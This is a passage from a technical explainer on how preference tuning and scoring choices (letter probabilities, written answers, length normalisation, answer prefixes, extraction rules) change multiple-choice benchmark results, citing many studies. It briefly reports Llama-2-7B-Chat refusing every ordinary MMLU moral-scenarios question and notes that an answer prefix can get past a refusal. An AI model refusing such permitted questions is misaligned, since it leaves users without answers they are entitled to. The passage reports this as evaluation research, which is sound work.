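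*The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) proves that temperature scaling is the only adjustment that never changes the model's choice, among those that multiply the logits by a fixed matrix and add a fixed vector. A constant bonus for one letter can change the choice. In the example above, adding 0.3 to the second letter's logit puts that letter ahead. Preference tuning can have this kind of effect because differences in reward shift the log-odds between answers.

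Accuracy can thus improve while calibration gets worse. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found that, even before chat models existed, advances in neural networks had reduced classification errors but worsened calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that tuning raised both letter-scored accuracy and calibration error on MMLU. The rise in accuracy shows that tuning did more than sharpen the letter probabilities, because sharpening alone would have left accuracy unchanged.

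The proof covers only sharpening of the next-token distribution, while preference tuning acts on complete responses. Suppose "A" has a probability of 0.40 and always leads to the same explanation, while "B" has 0.60, split equally among three explanations. The complete responses have probabilities of 0.40, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.20. Squaring and rescaling them gives "A" about 57% of the total, so the preferred letter changes from "B" to "A". Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpen Without Search*, explain more generally that sharpening whole answers takes probability away from openings whose continuations are all uncertain. If every response ends right after the letter, this reversal can't happen.

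Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues measure sharpening by plotting a trained model's next-token log-probabilities against those of the original model. Pure next-token sharpening gives a straight line with slope $\alpha$. Their method, which trains a model to sharpen whole answers, produced typical slopes from 1.19 to 2.02. The same plot for a base and a tuned checkpoint would show how far tuning departed from sharpening.

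### Scores that do change

Suppose a model gives the probabilities 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10 on each of 100 questions and is perfectly calibrated, so its top letter is correct on 40 questions, its second on 30, its third on 20 and its fourth on 10. Squaring the probabilities has these effects:

| Measure | Before | After squaring |
|---|---|---|
| Letter-scored accuracy | 40% | 40% |
| Accuracy with greedy decoding | 40% | 40% |
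| Expected accuracy when sampling at temperature 1 | 30% | 33.3% |
| Expected calibration error (ECE), top choice | 0 | 0.133 |
| Log loss | 1.280 | 1.356 |
| Brier score | 0.700 | 0.727 |

Log loss is the average of $-\log p$ for the correct answer. If the first letter is correct, squaring raises its probability from 0.40 to 0.53 and lowers its loss from 0.92 to 0.63. If the fourth is correct, its probability falls from 0.10 to 0.03 and its loss rises from 2.30 to 3.40. Because the model in this example is calibrated, squaring raises its average loss, but sharpening can help an underconfident model. If the letters had been correct at rates of 53.3%, 30%, 13.3% and 3.3%, the original model would have been underconfident, and squaring would have made it perfectly calibrated and reduced its log loss from 1.141 to 1.079.

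Sharpening the next-token distribution doesn't change a one-token answer under greedy decoding, which picks the most probable token. Sampling at temperature 1 uses the model's probabilities unchanged, so expected accuracy is the average probability of the correct letter. Sharpening moves this average toward the greedy score. In the example, sampled accuracy therefore rises, even as calibration gets worse. It would fall on a benchmark where the model's most probable answer is usually wrong.

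Sharpening can have a large effect on longer written answers. A model may give the correct answer more probability than any single wrong answer but still usually sample a wrong one, because the wrong answers have more probability in total. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 66.8% of 250 competition-style maths problems when it generated one answer, and 79.2% with a sampler that used sixteen candidates to imitate a sharpened distribution over whole answers. The sampler did not change the model's weights, so the 12-point gain cannot come from new knowledge. If tuning has a similar effect, some of the improvement in a tuned model's sampled score could come from sharpening.

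#### TruthfulQA

Some benchmarks report probabilities directly. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), in *TruthfulQA*, wrote 817 questions designed to draw out common misconceptions, such as what happens if you smash a mirror. Each question has several true and false reference answers. Their multiple-choice score, now usually called MC2, is the share of the total probability that the model gives to the true ones. *TruthFlow* (2025) writes it as

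$$\mathrm{MC2}=\frac{\sum_{a\in\text{true}}p(a\mid x)}{\sum_{a\in\text{true}}p(a\mid x)+\sum_{a\in\text{false}}p(a\mid x)}.$$

A related score, MC1, asks only whether the true answer has the highest probability among a set of otherwise false ones.

Suppose four reference answers have 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10 of the probability. If the first and fourth are true, MC2 is 0.50, and squaring the answers' probabilities raises it to 0.57. If the second and third are true, MC2 is also 0.50, but squaring lowers it to 0.43. Sharpening can raise or lower MC2 depending on whether the most probable answer is true. Lin and colleagues found that no model they tested did significantly better than guessing on the multiple-choice task, so sharpening might well have lowered those models' scores.

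In January 2025, TruthfulQA's creators recommended a version that shows the model one true and one false answer. In their post, *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, they report that base models score substantially below chat models with similar general capabilities. Next-token sharpening cannot change which of the two answer letters is more probable, so this gap probably reflects a real change in which answers chat models rank higher.

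### Answers longer than one token

Answer-text scoring is less robust because sharpening each token's distribution can change which complete answer has the highest probability. Suppose the two tokens of option X have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5, and those of option Y have 0.4 and 0.8. Option Y has the higher total probability, at 0.32 compared with 0.30 for X.

We can sharpen the distribution by squaring each token's probability and renormalizing. If the remaining probability at each step belongs to a single alternative token, X's 0.6 becomes $0.36/(0.36+0.16)\approx0.69$ and its 0.5 stays at 0.5, while Y's 0.4 becomes 0.31 and its 0.8 becomes 0.94. The product rises from 0.30 to about 0.35 for X and falls from 0.32 to about 0.29 for Y, so X now scores higher than Y.

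*Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives the general formula. If $q$ is the probability of an answer $a$ after token-level sharpening, then

$$q(a\mid x)=\frac{p(a\mid x)^{\alpha}}{\prod_j Z_j},\qquad Z_j=\sum_v p(v\mid x,a_1,\dots,a_{j-1})^{\alpha}.$$

Each $Z_j$ depends on the tokens before it, so two answers can have different denominators. In the example, $Z$ is 0.52 for both options at the first step. At the second step, it is 0.50 for X and 0.68 for Y, because Y's next token was more predictable. Dividing by the smaller $Z$ raises X's score relative to Y's. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) describes the same tendency in generation, where lowering the temperature, compared with sharpening the distribution over complete answers, favours tokens with many weak continuations over tokens with a few strong ones.

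Sharpening the distribution over complete answers would instead change X's probability from 0.30 to 0.09 and Y's from 0.32 to about 0.10 before rescaling. Rescaling divides both by the same number, so Y remains more probable.

With length normalisation, sharpening can change which option wins even when it preserves the order of their total probabilities. For example, if a one-token option has a probability of 0.30 and a three-token option has 0.05, their average log-probabilities per token are −1.20 and −1.00, so the longer option wins. If sharpening squares the probability of every possible answer, and the squares sum to 0.12, the rescaled probabilities are 0.75 and 0.021. The averages become −0.29 and −1.29, so the shorter option wins. Rescaling adds the same amount to both log-probabilities, $-\ln0.12\approx2.12$, but averaging divides that amount by three for the longer option.

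However, averaging does protect against tuning that adds the same amount to the log-probability of every answer token. The average then rises equally for every option, while the sum rises most for the longest one.

EleutherAI's *Multiple choice normalization* explains that its evaluation software reports the summed score as "acc" and the score divided by length in bytes as "acc_norm". Neither score is a neutral default. Oostermeijer (2026), in *Accuracy and Normalized Accuracy under Length Bias*, found that dividing by length often over-corrects and favours long answers. He proposes a score that includes an explicit assumption about how long answers tend to be.

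Sharpening also does not explain the results for GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct well. Tsvilodub and colleagues found that even answer-text scoring beat letter scoring for this model, although letter scoring is better protected against the effects of sharpening.

### Competing wordings

Answer-text scoring also depends on how the benchmark's author phrased each option. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, use a question about what a person should use to submerge himself in water. The correct option is "whirlpool bath", and the wrong ones include "puddle". A model may give most of its probability to "bathtub", which is also correct but isn't an option. Because the different wordings of the right answer split the probability, "puddle" can score higher than "whirlpool bath" even if the model strongly favours some kind of bath.

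Preference tuning could make this better or worse by changing which wordings a model prefers. Here is an invented example:

| Answer | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| "whirlpool bath" | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| "bathtub" | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| "puddle" | 0.15 | 0.12 |

The combined probability of the two correct wordings rises from 0.45 to 0.55, but answer-text scoring marks the model wrong because "puddle" is now more probable than "whirlpool bath".

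Holtzman and colleagues propose a version of the correction that subtracts an option's log-probability without the question. They estimate this log-probability by placing the option after a short neutral phrase, such as "the answer is:". For the largest GPT-3 model, their method raised accuracy from 33.2% to 58.0% on OpenBookQA and from 61.0% to 66.7% on CommonsenseQA, but lowered it from 57.6% to 53.5% on HellaSwag.

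To test whether competition explained the gains, one experiment reversed questions about cause and effect. It compared how probable each cause made the same effect, instead of comparing the probabilities of the two causes. The scored text was identical for both options, so their wordings could not compete. In one example, changing "it was 3 AM" to "it was 3:30AM" lowered the log-probability from about −16 to −20 in the original format, but made almost no difference in the reversed one.

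The researchers conclude that competition is the main reason the uncorrected methods score lower, but their results only partly support this. Reversing the questions raised the uncorrected score for four of eight models, left it unchanged for one and lowered it for three, including the largest, whose score fell from 85.2% to 83.6%. The reversed sentences may have been less natural, as the researchers suggest.

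Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, worked out when competition cannot matter. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the probabilities of the two leading options, and $M$ the total probability of all the options. Even if every other string were a synonym of the runner-up, the winner would stay the same as long as

$$1-M<p_1-p_2.$$

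If "whirlpool bath" has 0.55 and "puddle" 0.35, for example, only 0.10 remains for other wordings, which is less than the lead of 0.20.

In one study, listing the options in the prompt removed most of the competition between different wordings of the same answer. With the list and two solved examples, this competition could have changed at most 5% of the instruction-tuned models' predictions. Correcting for each option's baseline probability then generally lowered accuracy for the two strongest models, both of which were tuned. Applying this correction to a base checkpoint and its tuned version could therefore help one and hurt the other.

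### Same knowledge, different scores

Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, measured the effect of wording directly. They trained English models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, and Spanish models of the same sizes on a translation of the English training documents. Each language had its own tokenizer, and the two tokenizers had nearly the same number of characters per token. As a control, they trained another English model with 1 billion parameters on text they had translated into Spanish and back, which changed the wording but kept the language and most of the content.

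ParaEval, the proposed remedy, uses another language model to write up to five paraphrases of every option, including the wrong ones. It scores each option by its most probable wording and picks the option with the highest score. The table gives the standard English model's lead in percentage points at the 1-billion-parameter size.

| Compared with | Benchmark | Standard scoring | ParaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
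| Spanish model | HellaSwag | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| Spanish model | ARC-Easy | 2.3 | 0.3 |
| Spanish model | MMLU | 2.7 | 0.5 |
| Back-translated English model | ARC-Easy | 2.3 | 0.1 |
| Back-translated English model | HellaSwag | 4.4 | −1.2 |

The English control is the most convincing evidence, because its gaps can't be due to language. On HellaSwag, the remaining gap depended on which model wrote the paraphrases. It was −1.2 points with Claude's, −0.8 with GPT's and 0.6 with Gemini's, so the claim that ParaEval reduces gaps to below one point doesn't hold with Claude's paraphrases.

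In an earlier ARC-Easy comparison without solved examples, none of the usual corrections removed the English model's lead over the Spanish one. The lead was 5.3 points with summed log-probabilities. Dividing by the number of characters widened it to 5.9 points and dividing by the number of tokens widened it to 8.0, while subtracting the baseline log-probability reduced it only to 4.4.

ParaEval can lower scores as well as raise them. On ARC-Easy it corrected 102 of the smallest English model's answers but turned 149 right answers wrong. In one case the model scored "mutualism" above the correct "parasite-host" until ParaEval added the wording "parasitism". In another it correctly scored "They slow down" above "They speed up", but scored "Their speed increases" slightly above "Their speed decreases". The original wording had apparently made the model look more knowledgeable than it was.

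Janeiro and colleagues also paraphrased only the correct option, which raised the same model's score from 72.3% to 79.9% on ARC-Easy and from 33.3% to 62.5% on MMLU. Because this gave the correct option six chances to score highly and every other option only one, the gains are weak evidence for their view that many errors are mismatches in phrasing.

The controlled models were only pretrained, so the experiment does not measure how much preference tuning changes a model's wording. It also assumes that models trained on the same content learned the same facts, which is reasonable but not certain. Still, if rewording the training text can move a score by 2 to 4 points, a drop of that size in a tuned model's answer-text score is not good evidence that the model lost knowledge.

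### Which changes affect which scores

Tuning may sharpen the next-token distribution, reward a different answer, or favour another wording of the same answer. The table lists these effects separately.

| Metric | Sharpening | Reordering by reward | Changed wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter-scored accuracy | No change | Changes if another letter takes the lead | No change if the letters keep their order |
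| Greedy accuracy, one-token answer | No change | Changes if another token takes the lead | Can change if the model no longer starts with the letter |
| Sampled accuracy, one-token answer | Moves toward the greedy score | Can rise or fall | Can change if the model no longer starts with the letter |
| Answer-text accuracy, summed | Can change for answers of several tokens | Can change | Can change |
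| Answer-text accuracy, divided by length | Can change for answers of several tokens | Can change | Can change |
| Log loss, Brier score and ECE on letters | Usually change | Usually change | No change if the letters keep their relative probabilities |
| MC2 | Usually changes | Usually changes | Can change, though less if the reference answers include the new wording |

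## Why can token probabilities misreport the answer a tuned model would write?

A tuned model may open its response with "Sure", a refusal or the start of an explanation, and give its answer later. Letter scoring then ranks four tokens that the model was unlikely to write first, and the highest-ranked letter may not match the answer in the finished response.

### Off-option mass

Suppose a tuned model gives the first token a probability of 0.90 for "Sure", 0.04 for "A", 0.03 for "B", 0.02 for "C" and 0.01 for "D". The off-option mass is 0.90, and letter scoring picks A. The usual rescaling over the four letters raises A's confidence from 4% to 40%. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), an audit of model reliability, defines confidence both with and without this rescaling, and notes that neither version measures the probability of the answer a model writes after reasoning.

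With greedy decoding, the model writes "Sure" and continues, perhaps with "The answer is B." Suppose that responses opening with "Sure" end in B 85% of the time and in each other option 5% of the time, and that responses opening with a letter stick to it. The probability that the written answer is option $k$ is then

$$P(k)=p(k)+p(\text{Sure})\,P(k\mid\text{Sure}).$$

The model would answer B with probability $0.03+0.90\times0.85=0.795$ and A with probability $0.04+0.90\times0.05=0.085$, but letter scoring picks A.

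Under the same assumption, the top letter is certain to be the most likely written answer only if its lead over the second letter exceeds the off-option mass. Wiegreffe and colleagues derived this condition for competing wordings, and here it is applied to openings. The lead in this example is 0.01, far less than the off-option mass, so the top letter may not be the most likely written answer.

The letter score can still be right when the letters' probabilities are small, as long as the letters are in the right order. But the order might be wrong, partly because "A" is also a word. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a response that begins "A possible answer could be C". Letter scoring counts the probability of that opening in favour of option A. Also, a model whose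 training responses nearly all open with words has probably had little training on which letter should come first.

### The 2024 comparisons

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, compared the answer given by token probabilities with the answer the model wrote, question by question. They tested six tuned models on MMLU and on 414 questions from OpinionQA, which turns Pew opinion surveys into multiple-choice prompts. They asked each question with its options in ten orders and used greedy decoding for the written answers.

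To extract those answers from the OpinionQA responses, they fine-tuned a Mistral-7B model on responses that a human annotator had labelled. The model's labels matched the annotator's on 99% of held-out responses, compared with 55% for a rule that searched for a letter. They used a similar classifier for MMLU.

The prompts had four levels of constraint. The loosest asked the model to select one option, the next asked it to give only a single letter, and the strictest asked it to start its answer with a single letter. The fourth showed a dummy question whose answer was "C". The MMLU results come from the single-letter prompt. "Mismatch" is the share of questions on which the letter-scored answer differs from the written one.

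| Model | Mismatch | Accuracy: written | Accuracy: letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 51.4% | 41.0% | 34.9% |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 35.3% | 47.6% | 40.2% |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | 13.2% | 55.6% | 53.9% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 | 15.1% | 52.0% | 51.2% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.6% | 53.2% |
| Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct | 9.0% | 66.3% | 65.9% |

The accuracy gaps are much smaller than the mismatch rates. The gap is the number of questions that only the written answer gets right minus the number that only the letter gets right, so disagreements can cancel out. Disagreements where both answers are wrong don't affect the gap at all. Mixtral's two scores are 0.4 points apart, yet the methods gave different answers to about one question in eleven. Similar scores are weak evidence that the methods agree.

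Larger Llama 2 models had less mismatch on both OpinionQA and MMLU. On OpinionQA, the rate fell from 66.2% for the 7B model to 13.3% for the 70B model. Stricter wording also reduced mismatch on OpinionQA for five of the six models, but did not eliminate it.

The dummy example backfired, causing more mismatch than the strictest instruction in five of the six models. Under letter scoring, Llama-2-70B-Chat chose "C" about 85% of the time with the dummy example, compared with 32.1% under the strictest instruction, although its written answers were spread more evenly. The researchers shuffled the options, so a preference for particular content could not explain this. The model had apparently copied the example's letter into its first-token probabilities.

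#### The follow-up

*Look at the Text* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) added Gemma-7B-Instruct and tested how stable each kind of answer is under small changes to an MMLU question. The last two columns give the entropy of a model's answers when the researchers reordered the options. Entropy is 0 if the model always chooses the same content and 2 if it spreads its choices evenly over four options.

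| Model | Mismatch | Accuracy: letter | Accuracy: written | Entropy: letter | Entropy: written |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B-Instruct | 56.8% | 30.2% | 50.8% | 0.87 | 0.56 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 51.4% | 34.9% | 43.1% | 1.04 | 0.68 |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 35.3% | 40.2% | 47.6% | 0.96 | 0.62 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.2% | 53.6% | 0.52 | 0.52 |

Gemma had the largest gap, at 20 points. It usually began by repeating the word "Answer:", so its answer letter was the third token. When the researchers read the letter probabilities at the third token instead, the results became only slightly more robust and remained less robust than the written answers.

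Typos, swapped letters and swapped words produced the same pattern as reordering, with written answers more stable than letter-scored ones for the Gemma and Llama models and about equally stable for Mistral. When the researchers added three options ("No correct answer", "Refuse" and "I don't know"), letter-scored answers changed on up to nearly 70% of questions for the Gemma and Llama models, far more often than written ones. For Mistral, both kinds of answer changed on about a quarter of questions.

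The researchers also tried PriDe, a correction that estimates and removes a model's standing preference for each letter. For the two models with mismatch above 50%, written answers were still less biased toward particular letters than the corrected letter scores.

Llama-2-7B-Chat's written answers scored 43.1% in this study but 41.0% in the first, even though its letter score was identical in both. Written scores are evidently somewhat noisy.

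### Refusals

Refusals were a major cause of mismatch on OpinionQA, where Llama-2-7B-Chat refused about half the questions. Many refusals were ordinary text, such as a statement that the model has no personal opinions. Letter scoring assigns the model an opinion anyway unless "Refused" is the most probable option.

Refusals also occur on MMLU, where Llama-2-7B-Chat refused all 895 questions in the "moral scenarios" subject and so got a written score of zero there. Letter scoring gave a higher result on this subject because it can't register a refusal. These questions are about 6% of MMLU, so even random guessing on them would add about 1.6 points to the overall letter score. The written score of zero accurately reflects what a user would get, but it gives almost no information about what the model knows.

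Refusals also weaken the evidence that written answers are more robust, because a model that refuses a question in every option order counts as consistent. In the follow-up, Llama-2-7B-Chat's written answers showed no letter bias on moral scenarios for this reason. Refusals make the Llama figures look better than they should, but they can't explain the whole robustness result, since Gemma rarely gave answers outside the options.

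### Is preference tuning the cause?

The Llama-2-Chat models went through RLHF, and most had more mismatch than the Mistral models. This doesn't show that preference tuning causes mismatch, because the two families also differ in pretraining data, chat template and safety training. One of the Mistral models was also preference-tuned. Mistral AI trained Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 on public instruction data, but it trained Mixtral-Instruct with SFT and then DPO, and Mixtral had the lowest mismatch of all six models. Mismatch also varied widely among the three Llama-2-Chat models, from 13.2% to 51.4% on MMLU, even though all three had RLHF.

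The content of the training data seems to explain the mismatch better than the training method does. Either SFT or preference tuning can teach a model to open with a friendly preamble or refuse sensitive topics if the example responses or raters favour it. Neither of these studies isolated the effect of preference tuning, which would require measuring mismatch in an SFT checkpoint and in the DPO or RLHF checkpoint trained from it.

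### Newer models

Models still often have strong preferences for particular openings. Kim and No (2026), in *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration*, measured the probability of the first meaningful token in responses to grade-school maths problems. They then forced the model to begin with each of its 20 most probable tokens in turn and let it finish normally.

| Model | Probability of top opening | Accuracy from top opening | Accuracy from 20th opening |
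|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.653 | 87.69% | 85.41% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 0.773 | 92.48% | 90.25% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.974 | 96.39% | 90.13% |
| Gemma4-31B-it | 0.995 | 96.66% | 96.63% |

Gemma4-31B-it gave its 20th-ranked opening a probability of about 3 in 10 million, but was just as likely to solve the problem from that opening as from its top one. The base version spread its probability more widely, and its accuracy fell from 70.01% with the top opening to 55.30% with the 20th. This comparison doesn't identify which stage of post-training caused the difference. In separate training runs, RLVR steadily raised the probability of the top opening.

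These were free-response problems, and the openings were mostly words such as "First" and "Let". The experiment shows that a habitual opening can leave very little probability for other first tokens, such as answer letters. If Gemma4-31B-it opened multiple-choice answers the same way, all four letters together would have a probability of at most 0.005. The experiment doesn't show that letter probabilities are uninformative, because forcing a model to begin with "B" commits it to an answer, while forcing it to begin with a word like "First" does not.

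Evaluators who get probabilities from a company's servers often receive only the 20 most likely tokens, which can leave out some of the answer options. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026), a survey study, estimates the probabilities of missing options from the leftover probability. If it has no usable probability for any option, it treats all of them as equally likely, so the resulting answer comes from this rule, not the model.

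Cappelletti and colleagues tested how eight tuned models answer multiple-choice questions on 14 benchmarks. On MMLU, the most probable first token was a valid option letter on only 9.5% of questions for Llama 3.1 8B and 10.7% for Phi-4, compared with 85.9% for Qwen2-7B.

Llama 3.1 8B still had a letter score of 63.1%, and Phi-4 had 76.4%. When the researchers supplied the start of an answer, so that a letter would naturally come next, the scores rose only to 68.4% and 79.7%. So both models had mostly ranked the letters sensibly, even though they would rarely have written one. By contrast, Gemma-2-9B's letter score rose from 33.9% to 72.1%, so ordinary letter scoring had missed more than half of its correct answers. The amount of probability on tokens other than the option letters is therefore a warning sign, but a poor predictor of how inaccurate the score is.

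### Models that reason before answering

A model has only a fixed amount of computation to produce each token. When it writes out its reasoning, it can use earlier steps as input to later ones. If $z$ is the reasoning it writes for a question $x$, the probability of a final answer $k$ is

$$P(k\mid x)=\sum_z p(z\mid x)\,p(k\mid x,z).$$

Letter scoring at the first token leaves out $z$, so it measures how well the model can answer immediately. On a hard problem, the model may do much worse this way than if it wrote $z$ first.

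In *Mind the Gap* (2025), Llama 3.1 8B scored 61.47% on MMLU when the evaluators read the answer letters directly, and 69.64% when they read them after the model had written out its reasoning. Preference tuning can't explain the gain, because the model was a base checkpoint.

The mismatch is worse when the prompt asks for reasoning but the answer letters are scored before the model writes any. Li, Qiu and Xu (2026), in *Reasoning Instructions Can Break Answer Decoding in Vision-Language Models*, tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a tuned model that takes images and text, on 4,241 science questions. Its accuracy based on answer-letter probabilities was 80.76%. When the researchers added "Let me think step by step." to the prompt and scored the letters immediately, accuracy fell to 45.48%, and A was the top-scoring letter on 94% of questions. When they let the model write its reasoning first, accuracy was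 75.24%. That figure counts 215 responses with no recoverable answer as wrong; excluding them, accuracy was about 79%.

On the questions with images, the total probability of the answer letters fell about fourteenfold, from about 20 in a billion to 1.5 in a billion. Letter scoring got 83.49% of these questions right before the drop, when almost all the probability was already on other tokens, so the drop can't explain the collapse in accuracy by itself. The instruction also changed the ranking of the letters in favour of A, and rescaling their probabilities could not undo that.

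The researchers trained a linear classifier on the model's final internal state to find out whether it had lost the answer. The classifier recovered the correct option on 78.94% of the questions, so information about the answer was still present, but this does not show that the model would have used it.

The collapse did not occur in every test. Scores fell by 54 points on a set of questions about diagrams, but LLaVA-1.5-7B lost only 3 points on the science questions with images. On MMBench, another benchmark, the same instruction raised Qwen's score by 5.8 points. The short cue "Reasoning:" lowered Qwen's score on the science questions by only 3.6 points.

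### Which fixes help?

The simplest fix is to begin the model's response with an answer prefix, such as "my answer is:", and read the letter probabilities after it. Cappelletti and colleagues compared this with a prompt that tells the model to answer only with one of the options. The table gives MMLU accuracy by letter scoring.

| Model | Plain prompt | With instruction | With answer prefix |
|---|---|---|---|
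| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.1% | 63.7% | 68.4% |
| Qwen2-7B | 68.9% | 68.3% | 69.1% |
| Gemma-7B | 45.9% | 48.1% | 52.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 33.9% | 70.2% | 72.1% |
| Zephyr-7B | 57.5% | 55.9% | 58.8% |
| Ministral-8B | 62.1% | 57.0% | 63.9% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 65.1% | 58.1% | 66.0% |
| Phi-4-14B | 76.4% | 78.8% | 79.7% |

The prefix raised all eight scores, while the instruction lowered four of them. Zephyr, which was trained with DPO, gained only 1.3 points from the prefix, another sign that preference tuning doesn't always cause a large mismatch.

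The prefix doesn't always improve results in the researchers' own figures, although they say it does so consistently across all models and datasets. On a moral-judgment benchmark, for example, it lowered Gemma-7B's score from 77.5% to 64.3%. The prefix also doesn't always make the model write a letter. For Phi-4 on MMLU, the most probable token after the prefix was a valid letter only 41.2% of the time.

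Prefixed letter scoring often gave overall accuracy close to that of free written responses, but Mixtral's results show that two methods can have similar accuracy and still give different answers. A prefix can also get past a refusal, which is what people first used the technique for. That is useful for finding out what a model knows, but it misrepresents how the model would behave.

The evidence from opinion surveys is less favourable. In *Survey Response Generation*, Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025) had ten tuned models, including two Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on, predict how individuals would answer political surveys. Compared with plain first-token scoring, adding an answer prefix improved the match with people's real answers on one German election survey but slightly worsened it on an American attitudes survey. Having the model write its choice in a fixed format that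 allowed only valid options did much better on all three voting surveys. For the largest models, agreement across changes in option order and labelling (where 1 is perfect) was 0.27 with first-token scoring, 0.32 with a prefix and 0.74 with the fixed format. Because people's survey answers are not facts with an answer key, these results are better evidence about stability than about knowledge.

A third fix is to add up the probabilities of the different tokens that stand for the same option, such as "A", "a" and "A" with a space before it. Suppose "B" has a probability of 0.030 and "b" 0.002, while "A" has 0.025 and "a" 0.015. "B" is the most probable single token, but option A has the higher total, 0.040 compared with 0.032. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) reports many cases in which this sum changed the top answer.

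The sum has to be over probabilities. That paper describes its method as summing logits, although its own example adds probabilities. Adding logits amounts to multiplying probabilities, which penalises an option if just one of its variants is rare. *Counting on Thinking* (2026) uses the correct formula, in which $o_v$ is the logit of token $v$ and $V(a)$ is the set of variants of option $a$:

$$s(a)=\log\sum_{v\in V(a)}\exp(o_v).$$

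*Mind the Gap* found that scoring the answer letter together with the space before it, rather than the letter alone, raised accuracy by up to 11 points and changed which of 15 models ranked first on MMLU. The effect appeared in both base and tuned models. But adding up the probabilities of these variants only counts probability already on some form of the letter, so it still leaves out any probability the model puts on an opening word like "Sure".

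None of these three fixes gives a model time to reason. For that, the evaluator has to let the model write its reasoning before reading the probabilities of the letters, as *Counting on Thinking* does. The choice of token matters less after reasoning. In *Mind the Gap*, the gap between the two versions of the letter for Llama 3.1 8B shrank from 2.5 points to 0.5. The evaluator still gets a probability for every option, but loses most of the compute advantage that made letter scoring attractive. Ahnert and colleagues also read the letters after the reasoning, and still found that methods based on token probabilities were more likely to give invalid answers, especially with reasoning models.

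## What errors does scoring written answers introduce?

Generation scoring avoids the mismatch between first-token probabilities and the finished response, but the evaluator has to get a usable response from the model and then work out which option it chose. Either step can fail for reasons unrelated to what the model knows.

Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks with a total of 48,662 questions. They ran GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, four general open models and four open models specialised in cybersecurity. They scored each model with the benchmark's original settings and again with standardised ones. Reconstructing the original settings took some guesswork, because the documentation left out 36 of the 72 settings they checked and conflicted with the released code or examples on another 8.

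Researchers found 15 kinds of failure, several of which could change a model's score by more than 80 percentage points. Some, such as errors in the answer key, also affect likelihood scoring, but most arise between prompting the model and marking its answer.

### Getting the model to answer

The prompt for CyberMetric, one of the eight benchmarks, told models to reply in the format "ANSWER: X", where X stood for a letter. Four of the ten models mishandled this instruction. Of 500 questions, Foundation-Sec left 490 blank, and Gemma-4 copied "ANSWER: X" literally on 404. They scored 1.0% and 4.0% respectively, compared with 85.2% and 95.2% under the standardised settings, which removed the placeholder. A better extraction rule could not have raised the original scores, because the unparsed responses contained no answers.

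A stop sequence, a string that ends the response as soon as the model writes it, can cut off a response before the model answers. RedSage-Bench, a set of 30,000 multiple-choice questions, used a line break as its stop sequence. This works for a model that writes the answer letter first and then keeps writing, but Qwen3.6 reasons first, and it scored 0% because it wrote a line break before it reached an answer. It scored 85.9% after the researchers removed the stop sequence and raised the maximum response length from 100 tokens to 2,048 so that the reasoning could finish. The stop sequence was enough to cause the 0% score, but removing it without raising the limit might not have fixed the problem.

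SecEval limited responses to five tokens, but the service that hosted GPT-5.4 accepted no limit below 16, so it rejected all 2,189 requests. The evaluation code saved the error messages as if they were responses and searched them for option letters, which gave GPT-5.4 a score of 0.3%. With a limit of 16 tokens, it scored 81.4%.

Reasoning models can use up even much larger token budgets. In *Finding Answers in Thought Matters*, Jo, Lee and colleagues (2025) allowed five reasoning models 4,096 tokens per question on MMLU. Between 2.8% and 6.8% of the responses still ended before the reasoning was complete, mainly because the model had started repeating itself.

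The decoding method can also affect scores. CyberMetric's paper specifies sampling at temperature 1, but its code in effect uses greedy decoding. Primus-Merged, one of the cybersecurity models, scored 57.2% with sampling and 17.2% with greedy decoding, under which it often continued the instructions instead of answering. Primus-Nemotron's score changed by 11.4 points, and the other eight models' scores by 3 points or less. The placeholder had confused the two models that changed most, so their score changes probably reflect format-following more than knowledge.

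### Finding the answer in the text

RedSage-Bench's code applies three extraction rules to each response, and its creators do not say which one counts. Exact match requires the response to consist of the correct answer and nothing else. Prefix match requires only that the response begin with it. The third rule searches the text for patterns that usually signal an answer. Berriche and colleagues applied all three to the same stored text:

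| Model | Exact match | Prefix match | Pattern search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 90.7% | 90.7% | 90.2% |
| Llama-3.3 | 61.3% | 85.8% | 85.1% |
| RedSage-Qwen3 | 10.8% | 86.0% | 85.3% |
| Primus-Merged | 0.3% | 80.0% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-4 | 2.1% | 45.6% | 45.7% |

Primus-Merged usually gave the letter first and then kept writing, which exact match counts as wrong.

An extraction rule can also record an answer the model never gave. On one task in another benchmark, SECURE, Primus-Merged repeated the list of options or wrote an explanation on 950 of 1,072 questions. The rule took the first option letter it found, so a repeated list counted as the answer "A". SECURE's creators released no extraction code and the auditors reconstructed this rule, so the example shows that the mistake is easy to make but doesn't show that the creators made it.

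#### Comparison with human readers

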